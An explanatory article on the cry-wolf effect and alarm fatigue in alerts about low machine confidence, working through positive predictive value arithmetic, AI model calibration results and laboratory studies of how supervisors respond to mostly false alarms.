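# Cry-wolf effects and alarm fatigue in alerts about low machine confidence

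## Low-confidence alerts and why people stop answering them

A low-confidence alert is a signal from an automated system that its own output or control may currently be unreliable. It goes to a supervisor, the person who oversees the system and must decide whether to act. Examples include the chime that calls a driver back to the wheel when the car's cameras lose the lane markings, and the request for approval that an AI agent sends halfway through a task. When most such alerts turn out not to involve a real problem, supervisors start to answer them late or stop answering them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue.

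On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" and waits for the answer before it crosses. A team of human "fleet response" agents handles questions from the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to congestion on streets that were already full. The company had set up the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" when the fleet was new. After the outage, it began to change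 the software so that the cars receive information about power cuts and proceed more decisively.

The trouble that day was the number of requests, and nothing in the episode suggests that the agents had stopped taking them seriously. But if nearly every request ends with the agent confirming what the car was about to do anyway, an agent who has given that answer several hundred times has good reason to expect to give it again. The agent may begin to confirm requests without looking or leave them until later, including the rare one from a car that is about to make a mistake.

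### What the alert is for and what the supervisor can do

Low-confidence alerts are meant to save attention. One person can oversee a machine, or a whole fleet, without watching constantly, provided that the alerts flag the doubtful cases and no others.

A low-confidence alert is harder to judge than a fire alarm because it is about the machine that gives it, not an event in the outside world. People who respond to a fire alarm can usually find out whether there was a fire. A driver who takes the wheel after an alert will often never learn whether the car would have coped, because taking over removes the evidence. If a camera has misread the road, the same misreading may also feed the estimate of how reliable the car's steering is, so some of the worst errors arrive with no alert. And "may be unreliable" is a statement about risk, so an output with a 40% chance of error will be right more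 often than wrong. Before anyone can count false alerts, the designer has to define the critical event. The easiest definition to check is that the output was wrong, or that the machine would have failed if nobody had stepped in.

A supervisor who receives the alert can take over, check, wait or ignore it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe this choice as a decision under uncertainty with up to two stages. At the first stage, the supervisor considers how trustworthy such alerts have been. It makes sense to act at once if they are nearly always true, and it is tempting to dismiss them if they are nearly always false. In between, the supervisor may move to a second stage and cross-check the alert against other evidence before responding. Cross-checking takes time away from other work and is sometimes impossible.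 Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a remote smoke detector and a cockpit icing alert during flight, where people have only the alert to go on.

The harm caused by a late answer depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Waymo's cars stand still until an agent replies, so a delay holds up traffic. If a driver-assistance system keeps steering while the driver hesitates, the delay risks a crash. The designer chooses this default behavior, which determines the consequences of unanswered alerts.

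The absence of an alert is also information, so researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when there is an alert, from reliance, which is not acting or checking when there is none. A supervisor can show much more of one than the other, for example by answering alerts slowly but readily leaving the machine alone when there are none.

### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

Each time the system produces an output, the output is right or wrong, and the system gives an alert or stays silent. That makes four possible outcomes. An alert on a wrong output is a hit, and silence on a wrong output is a miss. An alert on a right output is a false alert (the technical literature says "false alarm"), and silence on a right output is a correct silence. Take an invented system that produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

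| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 45 hits | 5 misses | 50 |
| Output right | 95 false alerts | 855 correct silences | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the critical event occurs, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The hit rate is the share of critical events that raise an alert, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of uncritical cases that raise an alert, here 95 of 950, or 10%. It is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, which is much higher, at 95 of 140, or about two thirds.

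The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, which in the table is 45 of 140, or 32%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong, which is 855 of 860, or more than 99%. Engineers tend to specify a system by its hit rate and false-alarm rate, but supervisors never see those figures. As Manzey and colleagues point out, supervisors can gain a more or less accurate sense of the PPV and NPV from experience. When critical events are rare, the PPV can be low even if the hit rate and false-alarm rate both look excellent.

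Two further terms describe the system itself. Most systems of this kind compute some score of doubt for each output. Wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. The threshold is the score at which the system gives an alert. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two groups lie, wherever the threshold happens to be. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it follows from the two rates:

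d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the system in the table, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.56. A d′ of zero would mean that the alerts were no better than chance. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, built two decision aids for a laboratory task in which students sorted out faulty products. The better aid had a d′ of 2.6 and the poorer one a d′ of 1.05. Half of the products were faulty, so the better aid's red "sort out" signals were right 90% of the time and the poorer aid's 70% of the time. The invented system in the table is about as sensitive as the better aid, but two thirds of its alerts are false because only 5% of its outputs are wrong.

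### Why designers choose liberal thresholds

Moving the threshold trades misses against false alerts without changing the system's sensitivity, d′. Suppose the designer of the system in the table cannot accept 5 misses and lowers the threshold until the hit rate reaches 98%. The false-alarm rate then rises to about 31%, so the system catches 49 of the 50 wrong outputs but gives about 290 false alerts. A threshold that triggers alerts this readily is called liberal. A conservative threshold triggers fewer alerts. If the false-alarm rate is held to 1%, the same system gives only about 10 false alerts, but it catches 30 wrong outputs and misses 20.

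Most designers in safety-related fields set alert thresholds very low to minimize missed events, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach. The system then gives an alert at the slightest deviation from normal, and most of these alerts are false. Waymo's early confirmation rule came from the same caution, though the company has not described it in terms of thresholds.

There is a sound argument for tolerating many false alerts. If the system misses a problem, people can die, and afterwards everyone can see that it gave no alert. A false alert takes only a few seconds of someone's time, so hundreds of them seem worth accepting to catch one more real problem.

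The supervisor learns from earlier alerts, so the argument is wrong to treat each alert as a separate event that will get a proper response. Suppose that after a few weeks of mostly false alerts, the supervisor of the liberal system answers only half of them and can't tell which half matters. Supervisor and system together then catch about 25 of the 50 wrong outputs. A supervisor of the conservative system who answers every alert catches 30 and does far less work. Researchers use the term joint performance for the combined hits, misses and false alarms of the supervisor and the alert system. The figures here are made up, and a supervisor who does answer everything will do better with the liberal threshold, but the example shows why a designer cannot judge a threshold from the machine's hit rate alone. Wiczorek and Meyer report that in many earlier experiments, people working with an alarm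 system separated critical from normal events less well than the system would have alone.

### Cry-wolf effect, alarm fatigue and nuisance alerts

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people learn from false alerts to respond to later ones more slowly or less often. Wiczorek and Meyer describe the usual explanation, which is that false alarms reduce people's trust in the system, and people who trust it less are slower or less likely to respond. Alarm fatigue is a broader term that also covers reduced response caused by the number of alerts. People use it mainly about hospitals, where one nurse may hear alarms from several patients' monitors during a shift. Even if every alert were true, a person could receive too many to answer, which was the kind of problem behind the backlog in San Francisco.

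An unanswered alert does not by itself prove that people have stopped believing the system. Bliss (1993) noted in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* that people might also leave an alarm unanswered because their main task is demanding or because the alarm signals nothing very critical. In his experiment with 138 students, both conditions had modest but measurable effects on responses. A supervisor who ignores an alert may distrust it or may be busy with something more important.

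A false alert reports a condition that is absent, while a nuisance alert is correct but calls for no action. For example, when a transcription program marks a doubtful word in an interview, the alert is false if the program had the word right. It is a nuisance if the word is wrong but appears in a passage that nobody will use. The two feel much the same to users because both interrupt them and lead to nothing, but they need different remedies. A more accurate detector gives fewer false alerts, but it will still mark wrong words in unused passages. Only a rule about which errors are worth a person's attention can prevent those alerts.

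The terms for these signals also vary. Much of the research uses "alarm" for any signal. "Alert" is safer as the general word because some systems grade their signals by likelihood, using "warning" for a lower likelihood and "alarm" for the highest.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers on alarms usually trace the cry-wolf effect to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who reported a series of experiments on what he called the false-alarm effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, tested whether explaining why a false alarm had happened would restore the credibility of later warnings, and looked at personality differences.

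In his false-alarm experiments, Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock, a method he had used before. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid, and gave half of them a second stressful task during the wait. In the later false-alarm work, the danger approached in stages, announced as Warning A, Warning B and Warning C. In some experiments people could protect themselves, and they had three minutes to do so, from the start of Warning A until well into Warning C. Breznitz found that most of those who took protective action did so immediately after Warning A began. He then used instructions to limit the decision time, because he suspected that the moment of decision was the key to how fear related to protective behaviour.

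That pairing of fear with behaviour matters because a person may grow calmer about a warning and still act on it, and a designer of alerts cares mostly about the action. The finding about timing also bears on any system that gives its alerts in stages, since the people who acted at Warning A had already decided by the time the later warnings came. Still, Breznitz's participants were in a very different position from the supervisor of an automated system. They faced pain to themselves, the danger had nothing to do with a machine's judgement of its own work, and they were not handling dozens of alerts an hour alongside another job. His experiments gave the field its central idea, but later studies had to measure how strongly supervisors react to a given share of false alerts.

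Designing a low-confidence alert starts with calculating what share of the alerts will be true, given how often the machine is wrong. The designer then predicts how people will respond to alerts of that quality and, if the system is already running, checks its records for alerts that people neglect. After that, the designer decides which alerts to remove because they need no action, where to set the threshold for the rest, whether to grade them by likelihood, and how to let supervisors check an alert before they act on it. Driver assistance and AI agents that ask for approval both require all of these decisions, but the limits on the supervisor's time are very different.

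## Working out what share of alerts will be true

A designer can estimate an alert's positive predictive value (PPV) before any supervisor has seen one, using the base rate of failures, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, the base rate matters most.

### Deriving the PPV and NPV

Let a system handle N cases, and write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. There are bN critical cases, and a share h of them raise an alert, which makes bhN true alerts. The other (1 − b)N cases are uncritical, and a share f of them raise an alert too, which makes (1 − b)fN false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

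PPV = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

The same counting for the silent cases gives the negative predictive value (NPV):

NPV = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [(1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − h)]

The PPV formula is a case of Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use in the form of odds:

true alerts / false alerts = [b / (1 − b)] × [h / f]

The bracket with b depends on how often the machine fails at its task, and the bracket with h and f depends on the detector. An alert designer can improve only the second bracket.

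If a machine makes 10,000 decisions and 10 of them fail, a detector with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 will raise about 9.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of the 9,990 sound decisions). The PPV is 9.5 / 109.4, or about 0.09, so a supervisor has to open 11 or 12 alerts to find one failure. The NPV is above 0.9999, but a high NPV is weak evidence of a good detector when failures are rare, because 99.9% of the decisions are sound anyway.

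For a PPV of 0.5, false alerts would have to drop to 9.5, equal to the number of true alerts, which means a false-alarm rate near 1 in 1,000. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, the detector's sensitivity (d′) would have to rise from about 4.0 to 4.75. Both figures are far above the 2.6 of the better aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's laboratory study. Depending on how much harm a missed failure would do, the designer could instead keep the detector and raise its threshold until the PPV reaches 0.5, but then only about 8 of the 10 failures would raise an alert.

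With the hit rate held at 0.95, the PPV changes with the base rate like this:

| Base rate | PPV if the false-alarm rate is 1% | PPV if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Every time failures become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall about tenfold just to keep the PPV where it was.

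### The base-rate problem in practice

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) applied this arithmetic to warnings in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. They pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV, because danger is usually so unlikely beforehand. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a good system's alarms will come before one.

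*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), written for program managers in the US defense and homeland security departments, uses the example of an invented cargo screener. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a bomb. The screener raises an alarm on 90 of those and on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Its developer sees a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, but only 90 of the 590 alarms its operator sees are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.15.

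Cazares then sends the 590 flagged items through a more expensive screener, which has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04. That false-alarm rate is hardly better than the cheap screener's, yet 88 of the expensive screener's 108 alarms are true, a PPV of 0.81. Most of the improvement comes from the base rate, which is 1% in the cargo as a whole and 15% among the flagged items. The example assumes that the expensive screener is no more likely to flag harmless objects that the cheap one flagged than other harmless objects. If it is, the gain will be smaller.

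Supervisors seem to learn the PPV fairly well from experience. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave 56 people the same mediocre detector (hit rate 0.80, false-alarm rate 0.40) in a simulated chemical plant. They varied the base rate between groups from 0.05 to 0.8, which produced PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. Manzey and colleagues report that under such conditions the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41 as the PPV rose. After 100 practice cases, the participants estimated how many correct and wrong alarms they had seen. Their estimates of the PPV rose almost in line with the real one, though they were too low in the groups with PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9 and too high in the group with a PPV of 0.1. The participants heard a sound whenever they responded wrongly, so a supervisor who seldom learns whether an alert was true may form a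 much poorer estimate.

### What counts as a false low-confidence alert

The critical event for a machine that produces separate outputs can be a wrong output. It is harder to define for an AI agent working through a long task, because several actions may be correct at any step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

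The definition changes the base rate, and with it the PPV. Suppose one task in ten fails, each task takes 50 steps, and each failure is caused by a single bad step. The base rate is then 10% for an alert that the task is heading for failure, and 0.2% for an alert that the current step is the bad one. If both alerts have a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the PPV is 0.91 for the task alert and 0.16 for the step alert.

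An alert about low confidence can be justified even when the output is correct. Suppose a system gives an alert whenever it accurately estimates that an output has a 40% chance of being wrong. Every alert is justified, but 60 out of 100 of these outputs will turn out to be fine. Judged by outcomes, those 60 alerts are false, and a supervisor who has checked all 60 outputs and found no errors may well see them that way too.

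Collision alerts in cars have the same ambiguity. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, observes that an alert can prove unnecessary because a sensor wrongly detected a hazard or because a real hazard went away before the car reached it. Either way, the driver gets an alert and no collision. Similarly, if an output turns out to be right after a low-confidence alert, that one case can't show whether the system overstated the risk of error or stated it correctly.

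A large batch of alerts can show whether the system's error estimates are sound. Suppose it issues 100 alerts that each give a 40% chance of error. If about 40 precede an error, the estimates are sound, and the other 60 are false alarms that come with acting on a risk. If only 15 do, the system overstates the chance of error and the designer should correct its scores. The designer needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that precede an error, because supervisors will react to it. The designer also needs to compare stated and actual error rates, because the PPV alone does not show whether anything needs fixing. When the 40% estimate is sound, telling supervisors that about four in ten such outputs are wrong helps keep them from expecting an error every time.

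### What calibration guarantees

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the formal definition that confidence is perfectly calibrated if answers with a stated confidence of c have a probability c of being correct. With perfect calibration, a share p of all outputs with a stated error probability of p are wrong.

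A calibrated system's PPV has a floor. If the system gives an alert whenever p is at least some threshold t, the PPV is the average value of p among the outputs that raise an alert:

PPV = average of p over all outputs with p ≥ t, which is at least t

If a system gives alerts only when the chance of error is at least 20%, its PPV will be at least 0.20 in the long run, however rare errors are overall, because PPV is the average chance of error across the alerts. Fifty alerts that each have a 40% chance of error will contain 20 errors on average, but anything from 13 to 27 would be unremarkable.

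A calibrated system might produce 10,000 outputs, of which 9,800 have a 0.1% chance of error, 150 have a 5% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The expected numbers of errors in these groups are 9.8, 7.5 and 20, or 37.3 in all.

| Outputs that raise an alert | Alerts | Errors among them | PPV | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of error | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 54% |
| 5% or 40% chance | 200 | 27.5 | 0.14 | 74% |
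| All outputs | 10,000 | 37.3 | 0.004 | 100% |

Extending the alerts to the 5% group lowers the PPV from 0.40 to 0.14, still well above the new alert threshold of 5%. But 0.14 is an average across all alerts, and only one in 20 of the 150 added alerts finds an error. The remaining 9.8 errors are scattered among 9,800 outputs that all look equally safe, so the system can't flag them without flagging every output.

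Calibration does not remove the base-rate problem. A calibrated score already accounts for the base rate, so when errors are rare, few outputs get a high score and a large share of the errors can fall below the threshold. The alerts stay credible, but the system misses those errors. In the example, a system with a PPV of 0.40 misses almost half the errors.

A system can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless if its scores don't separate right outputs from wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but it has no discrimination. In the example above, every output would carry a 0.37% chance of error, so no threshold could pick out the 50 risky ones.

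### What miscalibration does to the alerts

The PPV can fall below its expected minimum if the system overstates its chance of error. If the 50 outputs marked as having a 40% chance of error are wrong only 10% of the time, the PPV is 0.10.

Overconfidence, by contrast, can leave the PPV unchanged while the system misses more errors than expected. Suppose that the scores in the 40% group are accurate but that the 150 outputs marked 5% are wrong 30% of the time. A system that gives alerts only at 40% keeps its PPV of 0.40, but it misses 45 errors where the designer expected 7.5. A designer who discovers this will be tempted to lower the threshold, but cannot predict the new PPV from the scores because the 5% scores are wrong.

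### How well current models' confidence tracks their errors

The confidence an AI model states with each answer is an obvious basis for an alert. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard compares stated confidence with accuracy on 2,500 very hard questions. When the exam was first published (its final set of questions was settled in April 2025), the models tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 percentage points. The most accurate model now on the leaderboard answered 55% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. Among the 12 most accurate models, the listed errors ranged from 20 to 57 points. That is a large improvement, but the errors are still far too large for anyone to assume that answers given with 40% confidence are right 40% of the time.

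The exam is a harsh test, since it included only questions that several leading models had got wrong. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found better results in *ConfidenceBench*, which tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the blind guesser, and the worst was one of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

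The two best models on those questions were poorly calibrated on the harder exam. Scale AI's figures for February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, show calibration errors of 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Calibration therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the model, so a designer can't assume that a figure measured on one kind of work applies to another.

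Some of the errors are toward underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models gave a confidence of 25% on these, equivalent to pure guessing, but picked the right option far more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Although it is among the best-calibrated models, an alert based on its low stated confidence would have a lower PPV than that confidence implies.

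High confidence triggers no alert, so the system misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested on mathematical proofs was well calibrated overall, and that for almost all of them the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest at high and very high confidence. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of only 0.008 at the top confidence level, and Claude 4.5 Opus had a gap of 0.05. For these two models, the absence of an alert at that level was roughly as reliable as the stated confidence implied.

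Agents that carry out whole tasks have done worse than models that answer questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance that it worked. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. A system that alerted a supervisor whenever the estimate fell below 70% would have missed 72% of the failed solutions. When the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%.

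Refitting the scores can fix their calibration without making the alerts very useful. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, a standard method, to fit a curve from GPT-5.2 Codex's stated confidence to its actual success. This cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a curve doesn't change the order of the scores, which was poor. Given one successful and one failed solution, the model rated the successful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Since 65% of solutions failed, nearly every solution would now have a stated failure risk near 65%. The alerts would have a respectable PPV, but the supervisor would get them on almost every task, so they would be little help in choosing which tasks to review.

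The failure rates in that study are out of date. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed coding agents with success rates above 99% on a later version of the same programming test. A detector's PPV falls as failures become rarer. With a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the PPV is 0.94 when 65% of solutions fail and 0.08 when 1% do. In the same month, the best score on Scale Labs' test of paid remote work was about 21%, so the base rate of failure depends heavily on the task.

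### When conditions change

A well-calibrated score is calibrated for the cases used to fit it. If errors become rarer and nothing else changes, the odds of error behind each score fall in proportion to the overall odds of error. For example, a system might be calibrated where 5% of outputs are wrong and then used where 1% are. A score of 40% originally meant odds of error of 0.67. The overall odds have fallen from 0.053 to 0.010, so the correct odds for that score are now about 0.13, and about 11% of outputs marked "40%" will be wrong.

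A change in the kind of case is harder to correct for, since the scores may no longer measure the same thing. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained 10 open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how strongly a model's answers concentrated on one option. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore have high confidence and would trigger no alert.

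Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured how far calibration carried over in a different kind of system, which listens for cars hidden behind a street corner and warns the driver. Refitting the system's raw scores cut its calibration error from 0.167 to 0.034. They then set the threshold with recordings from four junctions and applied it unchanged at a fifth, where the system detected 86% of the hidden cars, compared with 88% before, with slightly fewer false alarms. When they also excluded the fifth junction's recordings from the sound classifier's training, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose from 107 to 282 per hour. The listening car was stationary in all these tests. When it was moving, its own noise interfered and the same alert rule detected only 29% of hidden cars.

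### Estimating the PPV before launch

1. Define the critical event and what counts as one case. A monitor that runs continuously has no natural cases, and Cazares recommends counting false alarms per unit of time or distance instead. For Xu and Sankar's system, a false-alarm rate of 2% per short window of sound came to about 107 false alarms per hour, a rough figure because they had only six minutes of hazard-free recordings. If a driver met ten hidden cars an hour and the system detected 88% of them, the PPV would be about 0.08.

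2. Estimate the base rate from records of the same work, done by the same version of the machine if possible. Use a low and a high figure, since the rate can vary by place and season. If the records show no failures in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

3. Run the detector on past or live cases without showing anyone the alerts, and find out what happened in each case that would have raised one. Check a sample of the silent cases too, taking more of those that scored just below the threshold, because a small random sample will probably contain no misses at all. If the test set contains extra failures, as most do, keep its hit rate and false-alarm rate and discard its PPV.

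4. Put the rates into the formula with both base rates. If the records suggest between 5 and 20 failures in 10,000 decisions, the detector from the first example has a PPV somewhere between 0.05 and 0.16.

5. If the system produces probabilities, group the cases by score and compare each group's stated and actual error rates. Refit the scores if they disagree, and test the refitted scores on cases that played no part in the fitting. The average refitted score of the outputs above the threshold is then another estimate of the PPV, and a large gap between it and the result of step 4 points to a mistake in the base rate or the scores.

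6. Work out the number of alerts per shift as well as the PPV, and redo the estimate when the machine, its tasks or its surroundings change. When the PPV is already low, halving the machine's failure rate roughly halves the PPV too, unless the detector also improves.

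## Predicting how people respond to alerts that are often false

A designer who can estimate the PPV can roughly predict how supervisors will respond. In laboratory experiments, people respond to nearly every alert when most alerts are true. When most are false, some people respond slowly, some respond to only a share of the alerts, and some stop responding. The PPV at which this starts depends on how harmful it is to ignore a true alert or respond to a false one, how busy people are, and whether they can check an alert before acting.

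### Response times and response rates

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to a warning while they worked on a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, but they shifted clearly toward slow ones at 0.25, the lowest PPV tested. At middle-to-low PPVs, the response times formed two clusters, one short and one long, so an average would describe few of the actual responses.

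*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment from Bliss's dissertation. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching: they answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy, known as extreme responding.

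Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose three quarters of the alerts are true and a supervisor answers a random three quarters of them. The supervisor correctly answers 0.75 × 0.75 of the alerts and correctly ignores 0.25 × 0.25, so 62.5% of the decisions are correct. Answering every alert would raise that to 75%. If only a quarter of the alerts are true, matching again gives 62.5%, and ignoring every alert gives 75%.

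*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people also match in simple choices for money, even when the outcomes contain no pattern to exploit. The matchers scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Many of them rated the all-or-none strategy as better once somebody described it to them, so a few minutes of explanation might change how supervisors respond. Designers should be careful, though, because a supervisor who understands the argument and faces a PPV of 0.25 may conclude that the best policy is to ignore every alert.

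### Five PPVs with no way to check

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in the first of their four experiments. They used the simulated chemical plant described earlier, apparently with the same 56 students whose PPV estimates Wiczorek and Manzey reported. About six containers a minute arrived at a control station, and each stayed there for five seconds. An alarm system showed a green light if it classified the product as sound and a red light if it classified it as faulty. With no other information, the student could click to have the container reworked or let it pass. Meanwhile, the student had to solve subtraction problems to order chemicals.

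Each correct order earned 1.5 points. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, and either kind of mistake lost 2. The points increased the students' pay. After the practice round, the experimenters showed the students the true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. The students then worked through two blocks of 100 containers without feedback on individual decisions.

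In the second block, students answered about 16% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and almost all at 0.7 and 0.9. The response rate rose sharply between 0.5 and 0.7. Individual students' strategies differed a great deal. In the table, "nearly all" means at least 90% of the alarms, and the percentages are the average response rates of the students who answered a mixture.

| PPV | Students | Ignored nearly all | Answered a mixture | Answered nearly all |
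|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 (20%) | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 (47%) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 (66%) | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 (84%) | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students with a PPV of 0.5 or below, 16 ignored nearly all the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. The average response rates at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the PPV, as perfect matching would predict, but mostly by coincidence, because the averages combined students who ignored the alarms with students who answered many of them. Even the students who answered some and ignored others tended to answer more than matching would require.

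These results differ greatly from those of the earlier experiment, in which 90% of participants were matchers, possibly because the students could not check alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's later review of his own experiments at PPVs of 0.50 to 0.75. Extreme responding was rare (0 to 12% of people) where participants could check alarms, and reached 52% where they could not. In the table, 11 of the 23 students (48%) at PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7 were extreme responders. The groups are small, so a few people either way would change the percentages noticeably, but the split between people who ignore alarms and people who answer a share of them is clear.

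### When ignoring an alert is the right decision

A supervisor who ignores alerts may simply be choosing the cheaper mistake. Let p be the PPV, F the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a miss, counted as the harm that a response would have prevented minus the effort of responding. Answering an alert costs F if the alert is false, so the average cost is (1 − p)F. Ignoring it costs M if the alert is true, or pM on average. Answering is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

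p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is as harmful as a needless response, answering an alert is worthwhile only when the PPV is above 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 0.01, so a supervisor should answer even when 98 of 100 alerts are false.

The rule is easier to apply as M / F > (1 − p) / p, because the right-hand side is the number of false alerts for each true one. The invented system in the first section gave 95 false alerts and 45 true ones, so its alerts are worth answering if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a needless response. For the detector with a PPV of 0.09, M / F has to be above about 10. If a response prevents the harm only half the time, M is about half as large and the supervisor needs a higher PPV.

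F can be larger than the few seconds that designers tend to assume. When a supervisor has more alerts than time, each needless response takes time from another alert, and F includes whatever the supervisor misses there. A false alert about one danger can also cause a person to miss another. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, measured this effect with 99 professional airport screeners. A detection system drew a red frame around areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. For some of the screeners, the system sometimes drew a frame in the wrong place on the image of a bag that contained a gun or a knife. The detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower among these screeners than among those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags.

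By the same rule, most of the students who ignored alarms in the chemical plant were right to do so. A correct decision was worth 4 points more than a wrong one for both kinds of mistake, so answering and ignoring earned equal points at a PPV of 0.5. Answering also took time from the orders, which put the limit slightly above 0.5. At a PPV of 0.3, ignoring an alarm earned 0.8 points on average and answering it lost 0.8. Students who answered 47% of the alarms at random would have earned about 0.05 points per alarm, barely more than by tossing a coin. The students who showed the strongest cry-wolf effect therefore used the strategy that paid best, and those who kept answering some of the false alarms gave up money. Manzey and colleagues also make this point, adding that the strategy is rational for maximizing correct decisions but not for safety.

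Experiments with equal penalties therefore can't show how many people would ignore the same alarms if a miss were far worse. If the penalty for a miss were ten times that for a needless response, the limit would be 0.09, and all seven students who ignored the alarms at a PPV of 0.1 should have answered every one. Perhaps they would have, since there are signs that people dislike misses more than the points justify. Three students answered nearly every alarm even though at least half were false, and when Manzey and colleagues let other students check alarms in later experiments, most did so rather than ignore them. The chemical-plant story may have made a miss feel more serious than a loss of 2 points.

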